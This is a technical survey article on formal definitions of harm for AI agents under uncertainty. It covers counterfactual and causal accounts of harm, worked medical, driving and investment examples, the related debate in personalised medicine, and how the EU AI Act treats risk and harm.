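# Formal specification of harm-minimising constraints for AI agents acting under uncertainty

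## What a formal harm constraint must specify

A harm-minimising constraint is a rule that limits the harm an AI agent may do while carrying out a task. An agent is any system that selects actions, such as a self-driving car, a program that recommends treatments, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The constraint is formal if it is written in mathematics or logic, so that a program can compute whether an action complies and an outsider can check the answer. Work on such constraints draws on causal modelling, decision theory, the logic of obligation and software verification.

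The idea of a constraint against harm is much older than the mathematics. Medical ethics has "first, do no harm", John Stuart Mill based a theory of liberty on a harm principle, and Isaac Asimov's fictional robots may not harm humanity "or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that Asimov's clause is ambiguous, because a robot that does nothing might be causing harm or might only be failing to confer a benefit.

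People use judgement to decide what counts as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they have no informal understanding of harm. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The paper quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who described attempts to explain harm as "a mess" and proposed replacing the notion with better-behaved ones.

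Their own example shows how the plain instruction fails. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the procedure allows him 10 seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. A ban on every harmful action rules out all the options here. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes such a ban, by Lindner, and notes that it gives no clear guidance once some harm is inevitable. The ban also does not settle whether the car harmed Bob. He is worse off than if he had not been injured but better off than if the car had done nothing, and he says he would have swerved to safety if it had alerted him.

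### Five choices

In a constraint, harm is a loss that an action causes someone, measured against a stated baseline. Turning this definition into a working rule requires five choices.

1. Which losses count, and whose? Injury, lost money and lost privacy need a common scale before an agent can compare them. So do losses to different people, and simple addition can miss what people care about. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals match, but people would feel quite differently about a policy whose 1,000 victims all came from one poor minority than about one whose victims were random.

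2. Compared with what? The comparison is called the default, and it can be an action or a standard. For a medicine, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with a placebo; for a negligent medical decision, with standard clinical practice. Beckers and colleagues instead set a default utility, a level of how well off the person should be. Disputes about harm are often disputes about this choice. Suppose that an image classifier misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital answers that the classifier is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under its use.

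3. How does likelihood enter? An agent can average the possible harms by their probabilities, cap the probability of a bad one, or plan for the worst case. Averages conceal how a policy spreads its risk. A policy that is certain to do one unit of harm to one named person has an expected harm of 1, and so has a policy that exposes each of *n* people to a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. As Beckers and colleagues report, psychological research suggests that people find it particularly troubling to load all the risk onto one victim.

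4. Is the result a penalty, a hard limit or an obligation? A penalty subtracts some multiple of the harm from the agent's score, which means that a large enough benefit can buy any amount of harm. A hard limit excludes actions above a threshold whatever their benefit, and it can exclude all of them, as in Bob's car. An obligation states what the agent must bring about, for instance that someone receives a warning, and needs a logic of agency such as stit logic, whose basic statement is that an agent "sees to it that" something is the case.

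5. What does someone check, and when? Engineers can examine an agent's whole decision rule before release, block single actions while it runs, or ask afterwards whether a given action did harm. The information differs each time. Richens and colleagues accordingly give one formula for the harm an action caused once its outcome is known, and another for the harm to expect before anyone takes it.

A developer can also deliberately leave most of this open. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude language models lists eight considerations for weighing a potential harm: its probability, the difference Claude's action makes, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether Claude is the proximate cause, consent, Claude's degree of responsibility, and the vulnerability of those involved. The list has no weights. Claude is to weigh the harms against the benefits and make "a judgment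 call", and it may not assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. Only a separate set of hard constraints, such as never helping to create bioweapons, applies regardless of instructions. A text like this can cover situations that someone writing a formula would not have foreseen. But two careful readers may reach different verdicts on the same action, and no program can compute which of them is right.

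### Utilities, policies, causal models and formulas

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 also has 0.8, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

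Explaining that preference requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and random noise. In this example, the noise covers the differences between patients, namely whether the disease would kill them if untreated and how they respond to each drug. With this model, we can work out a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had the agent acted differently in the same circumstances. For example, to find out whether a patient who died after Treatment 2 would have lived without it, we keep only the noise values that fit what happened to her, change the action to "no treatment", and solve the equations again.

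If the fatal reaction to Treatment 2 strikes independently of the course of the disease, half of the 20% of patients who die from it would otherwise have lived, which is 10% of all patients. Treatment 1 causes no such deaths, because it had no effect on the patients who die after it. Richens and colleagues count exactly these deaths as harm. The amount of harm depends on the definition, and on the rival account of Beckers and colleagues, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%.

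Most agents act more than once. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Policies are usually defined in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a delivery robot finds a person standing in a doorway. If it drives on, it bumps the person with probability 0.1. For each time step it waits, the person leaves with probability 0.5. Under the policy "wait until the doorway is clear, then go", the robot bumps nobody and waits two steps on average.

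Policies matter for chatbots too, because many different people may send the same message. Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending a message and choose the best response to all of them. On this view, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

The remaining tool is logic. A formula is a statement with exact truth conditions, and a model is a mathematical structure in which the formula is true or false. Beckers and colleagues write [*Y* ← *y*]φ for "if *Y* were set to *y*, φ would hold". Bob's complaint becomes [*alert* ← *yes*](*Bob unhurt*). This formula is false in a causal model where he needs the full 10 seconds to react, because the crash happens after 8, and true in one where he reacts within 5 seconds and steers well. A proof that an agent satisfies a formula therefore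 holds for the model used in the proof, and applies to real driving only as far as that model describes it accurately.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent that tries to avoid harm can be unsure which outcome will occur, which model of the world is right, or whether its rule captures what people meant by harm. Each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy.

Uncertainty about outcomes is the easiest kind to handle. A doctor may know that Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients without knowing whether it will kill this one. Decision theory has well-studied rules for such cases, and Beckers and colleagues observe that all of them can be applied to harm. The agent can choose the action with the lowest expected harm, or choose only among actions that keep the probability of serious harm below a set threshold.

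Model uncertainty means that the probabilities or the equations themselves may be wrong. In the example of the two treatments, a clinical trial can establish that half of the untreated patients survive and that 80% survive on Treatment 2. But no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, so the trial cannot show whether the 20% who die on it would have survived untreated. The share who die but would have lived untreated is 0% if the drug kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 20% if it kills only patients who would have recovered. The figure of 10% depends on assuming independence, which a larger trial of the same design would not test. Richens and colleagues accept that data alone cannot identify such quantities. They assume that the causal model is known and derive upper bounds on the harm for cases where it is not.

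Decision theory has more cautious rules for cases where the probabilities are in doubt. An agent with several candidate probability distributions can pick the action whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. An agent with no probabilities can pick the action with the best worst case, or the one that minimises the largest possible regret. None of these rules helps against a possibility that the agent's model omits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to the agent's internal model, so an agent with a mistaken model can score zero on such a measure and still injure people.

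Uncertainty about what the rule should count as harm would remain even if the agent could predict everything. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps stand close together, one holding civilian refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone's decision depends only on the refugees' expected utility, so it bombs, and the camp turns out to be the refugees' own. They would have died either way, so they are no worse off under a rule that compares their fate with what would otherwise have happened. Yet most people would say that the drone harmed them. Better forecasts of the rebels' attack would not remove that disagreement, because it concerns the definition of harm.

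Developers of language models face the same difficulty with ordinary requests. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes mistaken assumptions about a user's intent from execution errors, such as stating a wrong medication dose. For mistaken assumptions, it recommends working out which actions depend on them and asking clarifying questions. Asking helps when someone is available to answer and there is time to wait, but Bob's car had no one to ask and no time. The questions also go only to the people giving the instructions, while the harm may fall on someone else.

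### Harm and risk in the EU AI Act

European law already relies on the concept. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left this wording unchanged. Its final text, from the Council of the EU, changes Article 3's definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size.

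The EU AI Act's 68 definitions do not include "harm", although Beckers and colleagues quote a passage from the Commission's proposal for the Act in which stakeholders stress the importance of defining it. Recital 5, in the adopted text from the Council of the EU, states only that harm may be "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic". Point 49 of Article 3 is more specific, listing the outcomes that make an incident "serious": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. But this definition uses the word "harm" without explaining it, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) considers many of its terms undefined or vague.

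The word "combination" is just as ambiguous, because at least three ways of combining probability with severity fit the statutory definition. Suppose that system A causes each user 1 unit of harm for certain, while system B causes each user 1,000 units with probability 1 in 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives both systems a risk of 1. A regulator could instead cap the probability of harm above 500 units at 1 in 10,000, which would rule out only B, or cap the probability of any harm at 1%, which would rule out only A.

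Providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category with its own testing and documentation duties, will have to choose among such methods. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires them to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article contains no figures and does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. Technical standards could supply some of this detail, but they are late. The Digital Omnibus cites their delay as one reason for postponing these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

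## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened

People who ask whether a treatment harmed a patient usually want to know whether she would have done better without it. Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues turned this account into a formula that compares the action with a chosen default action, which need not be "do nothing".

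### The formula

Take a person in context *x* (her medical history, say) who receives action *a* and ends up with outcome *y*. Write *ā* for the default action and *U* for her utility. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome *y** that the default action might have produced. The probability is a counterfactual one, which we work out from the structural causal model as in the previous section. If *y** would have been better for her than *y*, the difference in utility counts as harm. If it would have been worse, the term is zero, so a gain in one possible case never cancels a loss in another.

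Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit, *b*. To get the expected harm and expected benefit before anyone acts, we average *h* and *b* over the outcomes that *a* might produce. Theorem 1 in the paper ties both to ordinary expected utility:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

This holds because, for any pair of outcomes, either the gain or the loss is zero, so gain minus loss equals the difference in utility, and averaging preserves this equality. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore gives harm no special weight. If one action carries 5 more units of expected harm than another and also 5 more units of expected benefit, the agent ranks them equally.

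Richens and colleagues remove this indifference by subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

*V* is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 0, the agent maximises expected utility. In general, an action beats the default only if its expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times its expected harm, so with λ = 2 the benefit must be more than three times the harm. The default action always has zero harm, because the formula compares it with itself.

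### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The two treatments from the previous section illustrate the formula. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In the causal model, these responses are independent of each other and of whether a patient would recover untreated. Utility is again 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment.

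| Action | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Expected *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

The expected harm is the share of patients who die on a treatment but would have lived without it, which is 0% for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2, as before. Treatment 2 makes up for those deaths by saving more of the patients whom the disease would have killed, so overall survival is the same and any positive λ favours Treatment 1. If Treatment 1 were unavailable, the agent would still give Treatment 2 for any λ below 3.

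All of these figures depend on the default action. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. If the person who failed to treat her was a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is 0. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1. That drug would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the harm is 0.6. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. The user must specify it, just as the designers of a drug trial must specify what the control group receives.

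Sometimes the user must also say which causal routes count. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2 from him. By the plain formula, Alice did no harm, because Bob would have lost more if she had stayed away. To conclude that she harmed him by $1, we have to hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. Now suppose Alice shoots a captive Bob to spare him death by torture at Eve's hands. The equations are identical, but Richens and colleagues think the plain formula's result, that Alice did not harm Bob, is correct in this case. To check an agent's harm figures, an outsider therefore needs to know its model, its default action and which causal routes it counts.

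### What recovery rates leave open

The figure of 0.1 for Treatment 2 assumes independence, and as we saw, a trial that records only recoveries leaves the harm anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The upper end follows from a general bound. The patients whom a treatment harms are those who would recover untreated and who die when treated, and they cannot outnumber either group:

P(harm) ≤ min{P(recovers untreated), P(dies treated)} = min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2

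The same range applies to Treatment 1, because it has the same recovery rates. We know that Treatment 1 harms nobody only from the example's stipulation that it has no effect on the patients it fails to cure.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm with its upper bound. This guarantees that the agent never accepts a worse ratio of benefit to harm than λ allows. With this substitution, *V* is 0.8 − 0.2λ for either treatment, which exceeds the 0.5 for no treatment whenever λ is below 1.5. So an agent with moderate harm aversion can conclude from recovery rates alone that it should treat the patient, but it cannot tell which drug to use, which is the question the definition was meant to answer.

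### An investment and a drug dose

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show that harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice puts $80 into the stock market and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and give back her $80.

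An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A variance-averse agent subtracts some multiple of the variance from the expected return. If the multiple is 0.004, the trade scores 110 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 70, while cancelling scores 80 because it leaves no variance. The agent therefore cancels, and Alice loses an investment that was worth $100 on average. With a multiple below about 0.0031, the agent enlarges the stake instead, and no multiple makes it choose the trade. The variance of 10,000 comes from the market and would exist even if the agent did nothing, but the objective penalises every option that keeps the investment for it.

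A harm-averse agent compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The trade then has zero harm and scores 110 at every λ. Multiplying by 20 has an expected return of $2,000 and an expected harm of about $158, so the agent switches to the trade only when λ exceeds about 11.9, which is a high threshold. An agent with λ = 10 would still stake twenty times Alice's money, although the return is negative about one time in six and her loss would then be twenty times as large. The harm penalty excludes market losses that would have happened anyway, but a large enough expected gain can still outweigh it.

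The second illustration uses a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted in a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. Average improvement peaks at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose would cut expected harm by 90% and reduce the drug's average effect by only 2%.

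These percentages describe a very small harm: with the published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ had to be so large to move the dose by 2 mg. Utility in this model is symptom relief alone, so side effects do not count as harm. No trial can show how the same patient would have fared at the same moment on another dose, so the harm figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's individual response carries over from one dose to another.

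### Objectives computed from outcomes alone

Richens and colleagues also make the much broader claim that an agent cannot reliably avoid harm if its objective depends only on what happens. They call an objective factual if it is a score J(a, x, y) computed from the action, the context and the outcome. Ordinary reward functions and learned models of human feedback are both factual.

Their theorems depend on a definition of needless harm. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if a policy that maximises it may take such an action.

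- Theorem 2: maximising expected *V* is never strictly harmful, for any utility function, environment, default action and λ above 0. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher *V*, and the agent would have chosen it.
- Theorem 3: suppose that the default and one other action are outcome-dependent, meaning that the best result of each is better than the worst result of the other. Then there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes maximising the user's own expected utility strictly harmful.
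- Theorem 4: suppose that the default and two other actions are outcome-dependent. Then for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes it strictly harmful.

The two treatments illustrate the idea behind Theorem 4. In both hospital A and hospital B, 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover on either treatment. In A, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, as before. In B, everyone who dies on Treatment 1 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 20%, while Treatment 2 still harms 10%. A factual objective depends only on recovery rates, so it ranks the treatments the same way in both hospitals. Favouring Treatment 1 causes needless harm in B, and favouring Treatment 2 causes needless harm in A. Retraining the agent in the new hospital would not help, because the new data look exactly like the old.

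Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. Their theorem establishes that at least one damaging shift exists for each objective, and the proof constructs that shift for the purpose. It does not show that every shift is damaging or that damaging shifts are common. In one of their examples, an assistant that manages Alice's health is trained on feedback from clinicians who penalise harmful choices. The theorem implies that some possible environment would make this assistant needlessly harmful, but whether Alice will ever live in that environment is a separate, empirical question.

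The theorems are also narrower than they first appear. Under the paper's definition, the user's expected utility can be a strictly harmful objective only when two actions tie exactly, because if a single action has the highest utility, no other action has "at least as much". Theorem 3 therefore applies only to ties. In the proof of Theorem 4, the agent must choose between two options that both carry some harm. If the default action is available, an objective that rewards taking it is factual and never strictly harmful, since the default has zero harm in every environment. An agent with this objective would be useless, but the objective is an exception to the theorem as worded.

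Theorem 2 has a more practical limitation. It holds in every environment because it assumes that the agent knows each one's correct causal model. An agent that had to learn its model from recovery rates could not tell hospital A from hospital B either, whatever its value of λ. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can lead a harm-averse agent to cause harm. The hospital example shows that the agent needs both information from outside the outcome data, such as a biological account of why patients die, and an objective that can use it.

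### The dispute over personalised medicine

Medical statisticians have been arguing about the same idea. Personalised or precision medicine selects treatments based on each patient's characteristics. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that these decisions should depend on how the individual patient would respond if treated and if not treated. They want doctors to consider the probability of benefit (she recovers only if treated) and the probability of harm (she recovers only if untreated), as well as the average effect.

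Mueller and Pearl point out that we can learn more about these responses by combining data from a randomised trial with data on people who choose for themselves than from either alone. In their introductory example, 10% of the people in the trial die, while everyone who is free to choose whether to take the drug survives. If the drug made no difference to anyone, choice could not protect people, so their choices must be related to how each of them would respond.

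Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule of treating whenever similar patients recover more often with treatment than without it. In their main example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, so the average effect is 0.28 and the doctor should treat. Trial data show only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.21, and Dawid and Senn do not see how such a range helps anyone decide. They also doubt that the untaken option has a definite outcome, unless the universe is fully deterministic.

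Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that medical ethics uses a concept of harm other than the counterfactual one. On what they call the interventionist definition, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with lower expected utility than the alternative for people with the same known features. Medicine often accepts a new treatment because trials show it is no worse on average than the old one. Some patients may still do worse on it than they would have on the old one, yet a doctor who prescribes it has met the standard of due care. If meeting that standard satisfies "do no harm", then the principle cannot be about counterfactual harm.

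Mueller and Pearl replied with an example of a harmful treatment that, they said, only a counterfactual analysis would detect. Sarvet and Stensrud answered in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the comparison was uneven, because Mueller and Pearl had used the non-experimental data only in the counterfactual analysis. When both analyses use all the data, they always agree on whether harm is present.

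*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives an example of how an interventionist would use the extra data. The trial's recovery rates are again 49% with treatment and 21% without. In a separate study of the same population, where people choose for themselves, 70% take the treatment and 40% of them recover. Of the 30% who decline it, about 47% recover. The trial's 49% is an average over both groups, so 70% of those who decline would have recovered if treated, since 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.49. By the same arithmetic, 10% of those who take the treatment would have recovered without it. Treatment therefore helps both groups on average, raising recovery from 10% to 40% among those who take it and from about 47% to 70% among those who decline.

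A counterfactual analysis of these data cannot prove that the treatment harms anyone. It could do so only if one of the groups did worse with treatment on average, and an interventionist would notice that too. The two sides therefore agree on whether the data reveal harm, but they may still make different decisions. A harm-averse doctor may refuse a treatment because it could be harming people undetected.

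Watson and Beckers, the second of whom also co-wrote the rival definition based on a default utility, reply to the complaint that the range is useless. Maximising *V* with no treatment as the default amounts to a simple rule:

treat if P(harm) < (average effect) / λ

Setting λ = 0 gives Dawid and Senn's own rule, as Beckers and colleagues had noted. For any other λ, a doctor does not need to know the exact probability of harm, because an upper bound below the threshold is enough to justify treatment. With an average effect of 0.28 and λ = 2, the threshold is 0.14.

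| What the doctor knows or assumes | Probability of harm | Decision at λ = 2 | Largest λ that justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | undecided | 1.33 |
| Trial and observational study | 0 to 0.16 | undecided | 1.75 |
| Both, and treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0 to 0.115 | treat | 2.44 |
| Both, and treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 | treat | no limit |

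This is a good answer to the objection that the rule can never be applied. Watson and Beckers find that the bounds justify treatment at λ = 2, with no further assumption, for one data set that Dawid and Senn had used to show that harm remains unidentified. In the case above, however, the decision depends on the assumption in the third row. Data can refute that assumption but cannot confirm it, so a doctor who relies on it needs some medical reason to believe it.

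Watson and Beckers also drop the determinism that Dawid and Senn object to. In their models, chance remains even after every cause of a patient's recovery is fixed. Suppose that a pill does nothing and that each patient recovers with probability 0.5 whether or not she takes it. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that she fails to recover with the pill but would have recovered without it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the formula assigns the inert pill a harm of 0.25. Watson and Beckers suggest using this background level to calibrate λ. In a deterministic model the same pill has a harm of 0, so two analysts with identical data could report different harms because they disagree about whether chance is real.

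A further difficulty arises when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a hypothetical case with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die (1) and the rest keep latent tuberculosis (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
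- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop a less resistant form (3) and one-sixth recover without side effects (6).

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm when compared with no treatment. The same is true of weak antibiotics when compared with strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched to the better option at each step would end up with a treatment that does worse than no treatment.

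This argument works against rules that count how many people a treatment harms. It does not carry over directly to Richens and colleagues' formula, which also measures how much each person loses and compares every option with one fixed default. Each option then has a single value of *V*, so the ranking cannot be circular. But the example shows how much the default matters. If utility equals the rank of the outcome, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. The default has zero harm and the other two have some, so any positive λ selects the default. A hospital that takes its current practice as the default would therefore keep it, whether that is weak antibiotics or no treatment.

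Dawid and Senn's ethical objection is the hardest to answer, and Watson and Beckers leave it aside. If the probability of harm in the earlier trial, with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, really is 0.21, then treating 100 patients leads to recovery for 49 who would not otherwise have recovered and prevents it for 21 who would have. At λ = 2 the rule withholds treatment, because 49 is less than 3 × 21, and only 21 patients recover instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule that produces fewer recoveries could be ethical.

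A defender of the rule can reply that counting recoveries assumes the point in dispute, that a death caused by treatment is no worse than a death that treatment would have prevented. Sarvet and Stensrud question whether the first kind of death is worse. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would cure both save a life.

The objection does not apply to the original example of the two treatments. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that prefers Treatment 1 gives up no recoveries, and any positive λ is enough to produce that preference. A larger λ is needed only to override a difference in recovery rates. In that case, λ is the number of recoveries the agent will give up to avoid one harm.

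## Harm as causing an outcome below a default standard

With "do nothing" as the default action, the formula in the previous section assigns no harm to the drone that bombed the doomed refugees, unless the user holds the rebels' behaviour fixed. Beckers and colleagues want a definition under which the drone harmed the refugees without that adjustment. They ask whether the action caused the bad outcome, instead of whether the person would have been better off without it. They also replace the default action with a default utility, a standard of how well off the person should be. Their 2022 paper defines only whether an action did harm. *Quantifying Harm*, which they expanded in a 2026 revision, also defines how much.

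### Causing one outcome rather than another

Beckers and colleagues treat causation as a contrast, in which doing *x* rather than *x′* caused outcome *o* rather than *o′*. Such a claim is true in a causal model if three conditions hold.

- AC1: the agent did *x*, and the outcome was *o*.
- AC2: there is a set of variables such that, if we keep them at the values they actually had and change the action to *x′*, the outcome becomes *o′*.
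- AC3: the cause has no superfluous parts, so no smaller piece of *x* would satisfy AC1 and AC2. This matters only when *x* combines several events.

If the set in AC2 is empty, AC2 reduces to the ordinary but-for test, meaning the outcome would have been different without the action. The definition can handle the drone example because it lets us keep some variables fixed.

Suppose the refugees die if either the bomb or the rebels kill them, and the rebels kill them only if they are still alive when the attack comes. The bomb actually killed them, so the rebels killed nobody. If we change the action to "do not bomb", the rebels kill the refugees instead, so the bombing fails the but-for test. But if we also hold "the rebels kill the refugees" at its actual value, false, nobody dies. AC2 therefore holds, and the bombing caused the deaths. Philosophers call such cases preemption. The paper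 includes an example with the same structure, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body.

### From causation to harm

Action *x* harmed a person if two conditions hold, and a third defines what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm.

- H1: her actual utility is below the default utility *d*.
- H2: doing *x* rather than some alternative *x′* caused her outcome rather than a better one.
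- H3 (strict harm only): switching to *x′*, with nothing kept fixed, would not have made her worse off.

H1 distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit him. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds, but nothing entitles him to expect them. If the default is Robin without clubs, H1 fails and there is no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, a higher default is plausible, and under that default Batman harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters do not expect tips. The causal structure and utilities can be identical in all these cases, so only the default determines whether there is harm. Beckers and colleagues give no rule for choosing the default, and they regard this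 flexibility as a strength.

H2 covers every alternative in the model, including ones the agent would never have chosen. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. He could also have left Batman alone, and that alternative is enough to establish harm, even though his act looks like a benefit compared with what he would otherwise have done.

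The self-driving car example shows how H3 separates harm from strict harm. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and let the default be 1. The manufacturer's model has two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. The car steered, so it never hit the stationary car. If we hold that fact fixed and change the action to "do nothing", Bob is unhurt. The steering therefore caused his injury and harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. Bob's own model has a third option, alerting him, after which he swerves to safety. Compared with alerting him, steering also satisfies H3, so the car strictly harmed Bob if he could in fact have reacted in time.

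### The amount of harm

For a single set of circumstances, Beckers and colleagues measure the harm relative to an alternative outcome *o′* as

harm = max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

and take the largest value over all the alternatives for which the causal claim is true. The minimum means that the agent answers for a shortfall only up to the default, and only up to what the alternative would have delivered. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is the customary 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash, a tip of $5 does no harm and a tip of $1 does 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, whereas maximising the waiter's utility would take all $30.

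This formula leaves out H3 on the grounds that it rarely makes a difference, but it makes a large difference for Bob's car. Steering has a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing also has a harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the best alternative is steering into the fence. If the fence injury were a little worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would have a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing a harm of 0.4, so a car that minimised harm would choose the severe collision. This happens because the formula compares steering with an outcome in which Bob is unhurt, which neither option could produce. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version that sets the harm to zero wherever H3 fails. Under that version, steering has zero harm, so the car sensibly steers into the fence. A developer who uses the formula to select actions would need the strict version.

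### Recomputing the two treatments

Beckers and colleagues set the default at survival and, for illustration, assume that the effects of each treatment and of no treatment are independent. They find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under the default-action definition.

On Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so giving Treatment 1 rather than Treatment 2 caused the deaths of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died on any option, whatever else is held fixed. Treatment 2 itself kills 20% of patients. The disease would have killed half of these patients anyway, but the drug preempted it, as the bomb preempted the rebels, so all 20% count as deaths caused by the treatment.

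We can separate the two causal changes by making them one at a time:

| Compared with | Causal test | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment only | but-for | 0% | 10% |
| No treatment only | AC1 to AC3 | 0% | 20% |
| Every option | but-for | 16% | 16% |
| Every option | AC1 to AC3 | 16% | 20% |

The default utility is the remaining difference, and it matters more than either causal change. If each patient's default were her outcome without treatment, the figures would return to 0% and 10% in every row, because a patient who would have died of the disease could not fall below her default.

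The tie in the third row follows from a general result. When the default is as high as the best possible outcome and we use only the but-for test, minimising expected harm ranks the options exactly as maximising expected utility does. This is because the harm in each case is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the chosen one, and the average utility of the best option is the same whatever the agent chooses. The three tuberculosis treatments that Sawant and Stensrud used to construct a cycle would therefore tie, since their expected utilities are equal.

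On this definition, the only reason to prefer Treatment 1 is therefore the 4% of patients who die whichever treatment they receive. The disease kills them under Treatment 1, and the drug kills them under Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues instead prefer Treatment 1 because of the 10% who would have lived without treatment, which seems closer to what would worry a doctor.

### Objections from both sides

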